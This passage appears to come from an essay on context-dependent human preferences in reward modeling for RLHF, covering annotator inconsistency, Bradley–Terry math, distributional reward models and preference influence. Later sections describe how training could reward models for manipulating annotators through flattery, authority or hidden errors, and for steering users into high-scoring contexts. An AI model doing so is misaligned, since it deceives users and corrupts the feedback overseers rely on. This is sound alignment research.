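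But nobody recorded what made the reply look different, and we could explain any two scores in a similar way. A better test would show the annotator several other neutral replies, some after a complaint about biased chatbots and some after a complaint about unhelpful ones. If the two dispositions are stable, the annotator should give higher scores after the complaint about bias and lower scores after the complaint about unhelpfulness.

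This explanation doesn't fit the greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", as well. The annotator may have scored it against whatever other answers they had just read, but nothing in the greeting itself would explain three different judgments. The annotator probably didn't care about it. Someone can be indifferent to a greeting and still have firm views about whether an assistant should flatter a beginner.

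Inattention might also explain the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks, and that it varies with wording and content. But annotators can pass an attention check and still skim a greeting, since they have little reason to read it carefully.

They also consider the objection that a better statistical model of noise could handle all these inconsistencies. They agree that suitable models exist, but argue that a response with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that is informative only under a particular wording. This seems right. They also argue that the inconsistencies lean towards permissiveness, whereas ordinary noise would not, but this relies on the ratio that may count careful annotators as inconsistent. They accept that it is still unclear how common these problems are and how much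 they affect the trained models.

Scores have a more basic problem as evidence of how people rank answers. An annotator who lowers an answer's score from 87 to 54 may just be using the scale more strictly. If they would have lowered every other answer's score by as many points, their ranking hasn't changed.

### Scoring answers and choosing between them

Repeated choices avoid this difficulty. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants which of two answers they would rather receive, and asked again about 75 of the comparisons in another session. Participants favoured the same answer both times in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". We would expect this difference if people's preferences vary in strength, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. Participants could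 also say that the answers were about the same, so in some of the other 32% of cases their preference may have faded rather than reversed.

Annotators seem steadier when they judge something other than preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI answers were, then rated the same pair again after a substantial delay and in the opposite order. No rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. But one point is a quarter of that scale's range, so even these annotators could count as inconsistent under the 15-point rule for PRISM and PluriHarms.

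Ratings also depend on how annotators are asked. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compares the scores from 1 to 7 that annotators gave answers shown one at a time with the scores they gave answers shown in pairs. The two methods implied inconsistent rankings in 58% of 500 comparisons. The suggested explanation is that annotators focus on different qualities when they see two answers together. That would be an elicitation effect like those in the bet experiments, although some of the inconsistencies may be ties under one method but not the other.

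In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge Chinese paintings, rather than AI answers, both by scoring them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. Each expert judged 50 paintings on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique. The experts agreed with one another more when comparing than when scoring (0.795 against 0.697 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement). Zhao and colleagues point out that people use rating scales differently, a problem that comparisons avoid. The result doesn't establish which method better captures what an individual expert prefers, because experts can agree with one another for reasons unrelated to how stable any one expert's judgments are.

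The difference between rating methods was larger when lawyers assessed AI-written legal work. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model produced work at three intended levels of quality, and practising lawyers either compared two pieces or awarded points for a list of specific criteria. The average correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for points. But a lawyer could sincerely prefer a piece that the researchers had intended to be worse, so these correlations measure how well each method recovers the intended quality, not the lawyers' preferences.

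Asking people to explain their choices may not help much. In an experiment for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 annotators chose between AI answers, and in 200 trials the experimenters replaced the chosen answer with the rejected one. Some annotators then gave reasons for the answer they had rejected. Others didn't report noticing the swap but still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. They seem to have retained something of their first judgment even though they didn't notice that the record contradicted it.

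### Differences that follow a pattern

If people have context-relative preferences, their judgments should differ between contexts in a regular way. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim and Weibel (2026) compared judgments of the same content as text and as audio, using 100 prompts. The combined judgments of about nine raters were fairly reliable within each medium (0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text, where 1 is perfect), but agreement between the two media was close to chance.

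People agreed with one another within each medium, which they wouldn't have done if everybody had answered at random. So judgments can be inconsistent between two contexts and still be largely consistent within each. The result doesn't show that any individual has a stable preference in each medium, since the reliability comes from combining several people's judgments. Hearing a voice may also give people something new to judge, in which case the options weren't quite the same.

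*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that the weight people give to features of an answer varies with the kind of request, as contingent weighting predicts, and that some of this variation is common across participants. But weights estimated from the first turn of a conversation correctly predicted only 54.8% of 17,908 later preferences, where guessing would get 50%. The later comparisons paired answers from the same model, which may have been too alike for the weights to matter. Even so, predictions this close to guessing are weak evidence of context-relative preferences.

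### Changing people's answers on purpose

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to control the effect of the question in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A *preference model* here is an assumption about how people choose based on the value they place on outcomes. The participants compared short paths taken by a vehicle in a simple computer game. The experimenters first taught everyone that the vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal.

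People could compare two paths by the points earned so far (the *partial return*) or by how far each path falls short of the best possible play (the *regret*). Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from the goal, and two paths each take three moves:

| Path | Points so far | Moves still needed | Best possible total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour for one coin | −3 + 1 = −2 | 13 | −2 − 13 + 50 = 35 | 40 − 35 = 5 |
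| Straight towards the goal | −3 | 7 | −3 − 7 + 50 = 40 | 0 |

People who judge the paths by points earned so far prefer the detour, while people who judge them by regret prefer the direct path, even though both want as many points as possible. The experimenters tried several ways of moving people towards one standard or the other.

| What the experimenters did | Shift towards points so far | Shift towards regret |
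|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number for each path | yes | yes |
| Trained people to use the standard | yes | yes |
| Trained people, then gave them a different game | yes | no |
| Changed only the question | yes, but small | not statistically significant |

The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The other two asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" and which reflected "better decision-making". Only nine people answered each version. In a follow-up game with random events, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved people significantly towards a standard the experimenters hadn't intended. So even researchers who choose their wording carefully can't be sure which standard people will apply.

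Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed their preferences without trying to change the underlying values. This is plausible because everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so their different answers don't imply that they lacked a goal. But two of the reworded questions also named the standard to use, so people had to make different judgments. The experimenters had also given people the goal. An annotator comparing two answers about a short story has no such scoring rules, so we can't assume that a single set of values lies behind both marks.

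## What a reward model would have to track

A reward model gives each answer one score even when an annotator's marks for it conflict. To turn marks into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that an annotator picks answer x over answer y with probability

P = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))

Here r(x) is the score of answer x. Dividing P by the probability of the opposite choice and taking the logarithm gives

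ln(P / (1 − P)) = r(x) − r(y)

The log odds of choosing x therefore depend only on the difference between two scores. This is the Rasch formula with the other answer's score in place of an act's difficulty. The zero point of the scores is just as arbitrary, since adding 5 to every score changes no prediction.

The model's input doesn't include the wording of the developer's question, the annotator's deadline or the annotator's mood. If one of these changes the annotator's choice, the right-hand side of the formula stays the same, so the model has to treat the difference as chance.

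### One annotator and two frames

Suppose the annotator always picks the candid answer when asked which is more useful (frame 1) and always picks the flattering one when asked which the writer should receive (frame 2). A share *q* of the comparisons uses frame 1, and nobody records which ones. Training looks for the difference in scores, d = r(candid) − r(flattering), that makes the marks most probable. This is the difference at which the model's probability of a candid mark equals the actual share of candid marks, so

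d = ln(q / (1 − q))

| Comparisons in frame 1 | Learned difference | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41 | candid |
| 50% | ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0 | neither |
| 30% | ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85 | flattering |

The sign flips between the first row and the last, although the annotator has the same dispositions in both. The rows differ only in how often the developer used each question.

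The model would learn the same difference of 0.41 from an annotator who picked the candid answer six times in ten under either question. It therefore can't distinguish firm preferences that depend on the question from a weak preference that doesn't. A developer looking at the scores might conclude that an annotator with firm preferences hardly cared, even though anyone who knew which question was asked could have predicted every choice.

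### Ranking by Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's judgment but is missing from the model's input. Examples include the frame, the annotator's identity, the day of the week, random lapses of judgment, and which of several criteria the annotator was applying. In the paper's model, option a has value u(a, z) in hidden context z, and people pick the option with the higher value in their context.

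They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such choices ranks the options by *Borda count*, the average probability that people choose an option over each of the others. Once training has found the best scores, each option's predicted average win rate must match its actual rate, apart from a small correction described below. The predicted rate rises with the score, so options that win more often get higher scores.

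With only two answers, the Borda count ranks the majority's choice first, but adding a third answer can change that. Suppose 60% of comparisons use frame 1, and the developer adds a vague reply that thanks the writer for sharing the story.

| Answer | Rank in frame 1 | Rank in frame 2 | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 1st | 3rd | 0.6 |
| Flattering | 2nd | 1st | 0.7 |
| Vague | 3rd | 2nd | 0.2 |

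The annotator still picks the candid answer over the flattering one in 60% of comparisons. But only the flattering answer beats the vague one every time, which is enough to rank it first. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these figures scores the flattering answer about 0.31 above the candid one, whereas previously it was 0.41 below.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count can give people a reason to misreport their preferences. An annotator who wanted the candid answer to win could mark the vague reply above the flattering one in frame 1. The flattering answer's count would fall to 0.4, and the candid answer would come first with 0.6.

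The theorem assumes unlimited data and pairs of options drawn uniformly at random. It also assumes that training can give each option any score, with a penalty on large scores to ensure a single best solution (this penalty causes the small correction). Real reward models are trained on limited data, using pairs the developer chose, and have to score similar answers similarly. If most of the comparisons were between the candid and flattering answers, the vague reply would have less influence and the candid answer could score highest again. The theorem does show that more data of the same kind won't remove the effect of hidden context, but it doesn't predict the exact ranking a particular reward model will learn.

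### Strength of preference

Marks also leave out how much each answer matters in each frame. Suppose the two answers have these values for the annotator:

| | Candid | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 (60% of comparisons) | 1 | 0 |
| Frame 2 (40% of comparisons) | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 0.6 | 4 |

The candid answer gets the majority of marks and the higher learned score. The flattering answer has a much higher average value, and would still have the higher average unless frame 1 made up more than 10/11 (about 91%) of the comparisons.

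Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with more at stake. A company trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college, using feedback from its customers. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly improves the service for the majority but seriously harms students who need the money.

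Processing the comparisons differently cannot solve this in general. If we change the 10 in the table to 1, every mark stays the same, but the averages become 0.6 and 0.4, and the candid answer has the higher one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from comparisons will in some cases rank options differently than their average values would.

The two rankings agree if hidden context acts like ordinary noise, adding to each option's value an independent random amount from the same well-behaved distribution. The annotator's frames don't act like this, because they raise one answer's value as they lower the other's.

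Average value isn't automatically the better guide. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging a single person's preferences over frames is also a problem, because it requires a common scale. The annotator could say that one answer is "much better" in frame 2 and the other "slightly better" in frame 1, but the frame may also change what the annotator means by those words.

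### Three possible targets

Whether a reward model's score is wrong depends on what the developer wanted it to match. The target could be the response annotators give under the conditions in which the developer collected their labels, the response they would give if nothing masked their preferences, or the whole mapping from contexts to responses.

| Target | The score misses it when | Data needed |
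|---|---|---|
| Response in the elicitation context | it mispredicts new marks made in the same conditions | marks from a fair sample of those conditions |
| Response with masks removed | it reproduces choices that a mask distorted | comparisons with the suspected mask present and absent, and evidence about how it works |
| Whole mapping | it gives the wrong ranking for some context | the same pairs in several recorded contexts, with repeats in each |

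The annotator who picks the candid answer in 90% of unhurried comparisons and 30% of hurried ones shows how much the three targets can differ. If four fifths of the comparisons are hurried, the annotator picks the candid answer in 42% of all comparisons, and the model learns a reward difference of ln(0.42/0.58) = −0.32 between the candid answer and the alternative. That is the right value for the first target. If haste masks a preference for candour, the right value for the second target is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The third target requires two values, 2.20 for unhurried comparisons and −0.85 for hurried ones.

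A reward model that learns how choices depend on the conditions of elicitation only has to predict what people choose when they are rushed and when they are not. It doesn't have to classify haste as a mask or as part of the preference. A model that tries to recover the underlying preference does, and because the same behaviour fits too many goals, its developer has to make some assumption about what counts as interference.

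The third target requires far more data. Two wordings, two deadlines and two descriptions of the writer give 2³ = 8 contexts for every pair of answers, and ten factors with two options each give 1,024. Nobody can test them all, so the developer needs a theory of how context affects choices, such as contingent weighting, to predict choices in the untested contexts from those in the tested ones.

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, checking the quality of a dataset's annotations requires repeating the same items in different sessions, including equivalent items in different words, and presenting items in random order. Checking whether annotators understand a word such as "helpful" in the same way also requires several items about each quality and a record of who annotated what. The second and third targets depend on records like these, but the first can mostly do without them, which may be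 one reason developers so often settle for it.

### Adding distributions and contexts

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the model learn a range of possible values for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A large σ signals that something missing from the data strongly affects how people judge that answer. Another version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of several fixed values.

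They tested both on a public dataset in which half the comparisons record which answer is more helpful and honest, and the other half record which is more harmless. Mixing the halves hides which question each annotator was answering. The first version estimates how much of the variation in value depends on the answers themselves. Its estimate was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the mixture. The model detected the hidden question through this lower estimate, without any labels showing that there were two questions.

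The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", requests worded to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one, and how often it agreed with annotators about which of two answers to a harmless request was more helpful.

| Training data | Kind of score | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
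|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | single | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | single | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | single | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | mean of categorical distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | low end of categorical distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the low end of its range, so an answer that did badly under either question got a low score. Learning a distribution didn't help by itself. Judging by the low end makes sense for jailbreaks, where a harmful answer is worse than an unhelpful one. It would not help with the values in the two-frame example, because each answer is worth 0 in its worse frame.

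A distribution also doesn't capture how the values of the two answers change together across contexts. The formula treats them as independent, so the model can learn that both vary but not that the candid answer does well exactly when the flattering one does badly. If the only data are comparisons of one pair, with the candid answer chosen 60% of the time, they determine only the ratio inside Φ, about 0.25. Two answers with steady, nearly equal values fit this ratio as well as two answers whose values differ more but vary widely.

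The direct way to represent the mapping is to make context part of the input:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = r(x, c) − r(y, c)

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses reward models of this kind. A developer could train a separate model for each value, such as accuracy or warmth, and combine their scores with weights that depend on the context. Users could set the context by choosing a mode, or the developer could set it in the assistant's standing instructions.

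The model still needs the relevant contexts as input. Broukhim and Weibel found that judgments of the same content as text and as audio agree only at about the level of chance, which suggests that a model trained on text may be poor at predicting what people prefer from a voice assistant. Recording a context doesn't guarantee good predictions, as the near-chance results in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* showed.

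Ghafouri and colleagues would sort the labels before training a model on them. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, interpret constructed preferences cautiously while improving the questions, repair faulty tasks, and train on the preferences that pass. They would accept a choice made in 75% of contexts as a weak preference, which a Bradley–Terry model turns into a difference in reward of ln 3, or 1.10. They object that the same 75% could come from someone with no preference, or from a feature the model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the answers.

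The objection to relying on the percentage alone is reasonable, but whether a reward model should learn the effect of wording depends on what the model is meant to predict. A model of the whole mapping should learn it, provided that the wording is part of the input and the model doesn't treat that effect as a property of the answer.

### What strong optimisation does to a small difference

Small differences in score can have large effects once a developer trains a language model on them. In a common form of this training, a penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the earlier odds of giving one answer rather than another by exp(d/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the language model was equally likely to give the candid answer and the flattering one, and the candid one scores 0.41 higher,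 the results are as follows:

| Strength of penalty | Share of candid answers |
|---|---|
| β = 1 | 60% |
| β = 0.5 | 69% |
| β = 0.1 | 98% |

With a weak penalty, if 60% of marks favour candour, the assistant becomes candid with nearly everyone, even though the score correctly predicts the annotators' marks. If the annotator's two frames correspond to two kinds of situation that users are in, the assistant gives the wrong kind of answer in almost every situation of the second kind. If the developer had used frame 1 in 30% of comparisons, the assistant would have flattered nearly everyone instead.

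If haste masks annotators' preferences and leads them to choose answers with warm openings, the language model can raise its score by making its openings warmer, without improving anything an unhurried reader would care about. The model may also learn to create masks itself. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) suggests that training on annotators' choices can reward a model for winning them over by any available means, including flattery, an authoritative tone and hiding information. An answer that conceals its own errors keeps the annotator from noticing them, much as haste does. Annotators could therefore consistently choose such an answer even if they would prefer another once they saw the errors.

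A reward model that takes context as an input can give a system an incentive to manipulate the context. Comparisons within a context determine only r(x, c) − r(y, c), so adding 100 to every score in one context leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. This makes no difference for a language model that can't influence the context, but a system that can would earn an extra 100 points by steering users into that one, even though the points don't reflect anyone's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention this risk, though they think the approach may be adequate for systems that are limited enough. They also argue that a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one consideration off against another.

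### If there was no preference to miss

If an annotator had no preference between two answers, there is no preference for a score to misrepresent, so any score might seem acceptable.

For a single pair, this is nearly right. If the annotator tosses a coin every time, the long-run difference in score is zero, and as far as this annotator is concerned, the assistant may give either answer. But small samples rarely split evenly. In 20 tosses, there is about a one in four chance of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7, which would give a score difference of 0.62 or more. Strong optimisation would then make the assistant consistently give whichever answer happened to be chosen more often.

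A reward model also applies what it learns from some answers to others. Suppose annotators who don't care how an assistant says hello tend to click on the longer greeting. A reward model trained on these choices may learn to score longer answers higher, even in medical advice, where people do care whether an answer gets to the point. The annotators had no preference about greetings for the model to miss, but their choices can contribute to it missing the preferences people have about medical advice.

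An annotator whose marks depend on the wording may have no ranking of the candid and flattering answers, but still value honesty, want beginners to keep writing and hate the thought of someone wasting money on a hopeless submission. A score that follows one wording may serve one of these values at the expense of the rest. Without a ranking, the score can't be wrong about the annotator's preference, but it might be wrong about what the annotator values or what is good for the writer. The developer needs some standard other than the marks to check for these mistakes.

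### Systems that change the people they serve

So far the annotator's dispositions have stayed fixed while contexts varied, but an assistant that someone uses every day may change the dispositions themselves. Carroll and colleagues model this with a *cognitive state*, θ, which includes everything that affects how a person evaluates what the system does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

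In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, but if he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. If the system adds up his evaluations at the time of each action, three exposures total +100, so influencing Bob yields a net gain from the third exposure onward. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is best by the standards of every state the person could reach.

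They also prove a more general result for simple cases in which one irreversible action changes the person's reward function. A system that plans far enough ahead will always take that action if the person's average evaluations afterwards would be higher than the best the system could achieve without it. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent influence. A system that considers only the next step will recommend clickbait because the user enjoys it now, while one that looks further ahead can account for the user's later loss of trust.

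Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. Each counts different evaluations, and each has problems.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | permits any influence that the person ends up approving of |
| The person's at the start | can lock in early views, or lead the person into a life they come to hate |
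| The one the person would have had without the system | gives up on helping the person improve on that, and can still reward influence |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | may leave the system little to do |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | still rewards quick influence such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| One that the designer considers correct | the designer has to justify the choice, and pursuing it can still change the person |
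| All of them, so that none rates the system's behaviour worse than inaction | may permit only inaction |

An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates the third row. Derek wants above all to be a poet, and an assistant encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds that he dislikes the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still evaluates everything by what he wanted at the start. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training language models on human comparisons resembles the second row, since annotators judge an answer after it has affected them.

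Their framework counts both triggering a disposition and changing it as a change in θ, whereas a dispositional account would distinguish them. Suppose a user is disposed to favour flattery when nervous and candour when calm. An assistant could earn approval for flattery by making the user nervous, which triggers the existing disposition without changing it, or by gradually teaching the user to want flattery even when calm, which changes the disposition. Calming the user down would be enough to restore the preference for candour in the first case but not in the second.

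Neither kind of change is always bad. A therapist tries to change a client's dispositions, and a teacher may calm a nervous student before giving criticism. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics of Bob's example also fits a story in which the influence seems desirable, so a designer can't determine from the formal structure which influence is legitimate. Carroll's later paper with Zhi-Xuan considers aiming at *informed* preferences, the ones a person would have after learning and reflecting more. This works when people change because they have learned something, but not when they drift, deliberately take up a new way of life or adapt to oppressive circumstances, because their new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones.

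### Which context should govern

Even a perfect mapping from contexts to rankings of responses wouldn't determine what an assistant should do. If a user sends in a short story, the mapping might contain one ranking for people thinking about usefulness and another for people thinking about what a beginner should hear, and the developer would still have to pick one. A critic could say that making preferences relative to context replaces the question of what the annotator prefers with an equally hard question about which context counts.

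The simplest answer is to use the ranking that users give in the context where the reward model will be applied. A model that scores answers for anxious beginners would then track the ranking for anxious beginners. This works well when the context changes what the user needs, as when a professional editor and a child send in the same story, but less well when the context masks what the user prefers. Many users read in a hurry, and an assistant that matched their hurried choices would give them warm openings that they would see through with another minute.

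If users choose the context, their choice can itself depend on the context in which they make it. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. She made each request in what was then the context of use.

A different answer is to pick the context in which people judge best. David Lewis defended a theory of this kind about value in *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989), which counts something of the right kind as a value exactly when we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. As Nolan (2021) summarises in *What Would Lewis Do?*, for Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. The ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance, roughly a full and vivid grasp of what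 the thing would be like. "We" may cover everyone with the same dispositions, or in the limit only the speaker.

For the short story, this would mean asking the annotator to imagine in detail what happens to the writer after each answer. The writer reads that the middle drags, feels crushed for an evening and perhaps rewrites it, or reads that the story is a delight and then receives twelve rejections. Lewis would then ask what the annotator wants to want. On this account, an annotator who enjoys giving praise but wishes they enjoyed it less might value candour while mostly choosing flattery.

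Loeb (1995) explains the attraction of related theories, which appeal to full information. It is hard to see how something could be good for a person if nothing about it could move them, and what moves people when they know the facts seems a better guide to their good than what moves them when they don't. This also gives a principled reason to discount preferences expressed in some contexts, such as when an annotator has twenty seconds to compare two answers and can't have imagined what either would be like for the writer.

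The theory may not pick out a single ranking, though. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes the problem of nonconvergence, which arises if people's responses don't all agree. It could also arise for a single annotator. An annotator who imagines the writer's bad evening first and the rejections second may end up valuing something different than if she had imagined them in the opposite order, even though she imagines everything either way. In that case there are two ideal contexts, and the developer again has to choose between them.

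Another objection is that ideal conditions may change people too much. Murphy (1999) reports Connie Rosati's argument that learning enough to assess different ways of life would change a person so deeply that their new desires would have no authority over the person they are now. Imagining two replies to a short story is unlikely to transform an annotator, so the objection is weaker for annotation than for deciding how to live. It would become serious if an assistant tried to work out which career its user would want after living through all of them.

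People can also doubt the value of what they are disposed to value. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, describes someone who is very concerned with keeping their surroundings clean and tidy but doubts that this has great value. Lewis held that what we are disposed to value under ideal conditions can't differ from what is valuable, and asked critics for a detailed story in which it did. Svavarsdóttir thinks he didn't successfully defend this as an account of our ordinary concept of value, though one could propose it as a reform of the concept.

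Svavarsdóttir distinguishes two things people may want when they ask whether their commitments are worthwhile. They may want the answer, and then an oracle that predicted their ideal responses would save them trouble. Or they may want to go through the thought and feeling that the question calls for, and then they wouldn't welcome the oracle's answer. She suggests that defenders of the dispositional theory should adopt the second understanding. If that is right, even a perfect reward model couldn't do a writer's reflecting about feedback for them, though it could predict where that reflection would end.

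In practice, a developer would have no marks made under fully ideal conditions and would have to extrapolate from marks made under ordinary ones. Carroll and colleagues include proposals of this kind in the seventh row of their table. These proposals still require someone to decide which evaluation is correct, even though Lewis's theory gives a reason for the decision.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving up preferences as the target. They argue that most ratings in this kind of training aren't users' preferences. An annotator who judges which answer better follows the instructions is judging *goodness of a kind*, as one might judge a knife good for cutting without wanting a knife. Such judgments are evidence about the standard the developer cares about, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. On their view, an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, and the people it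 affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. For a general assistant, the standard is what a good assistant would do.

The annotator's two marks may answer different questions. "Which answer is more useful to the writer?" seems to ask about one way an answer can be good, while "Which would you rather the writer received?" seems to ask for an overall preference. If the annotator understood them that way, the marks don't conflict, and the developer shouldn't have combined them. But if the annotator reads both questions together and agrees that they ask for the same judgment, that explanation fails, because the annotator has reached two different verdicts by the same standard.

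Judgments about standards also vary with how the question is asked. An annotator may agree that a good assistant wouldn't discourage a beginner, and also that it wouldn't let a beginner submit a weak story to a publisher. Framing effects would therefore remain under Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal. Users' preferences would still matter too, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must learn what each user wants.

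It does offer reasons for choosing between contexts, which a mapping can't do by itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume a preference from one context carries over to another, and helps people make an informed choice when their options are hard to compare. With the short story, such an assistant could ask the writer what kind of response would help. It would have to word the question carefully, because the writer might say yes to both "Do you want honest criticism?" and "Do you want some encouragement?" Asking whether the writer plans to submit the story or is still deciding whether to keep writing would give the assistant better grounds for choosing between the two responses, or for writing a third that identifies the problem with the ending and says what is worth keeping.
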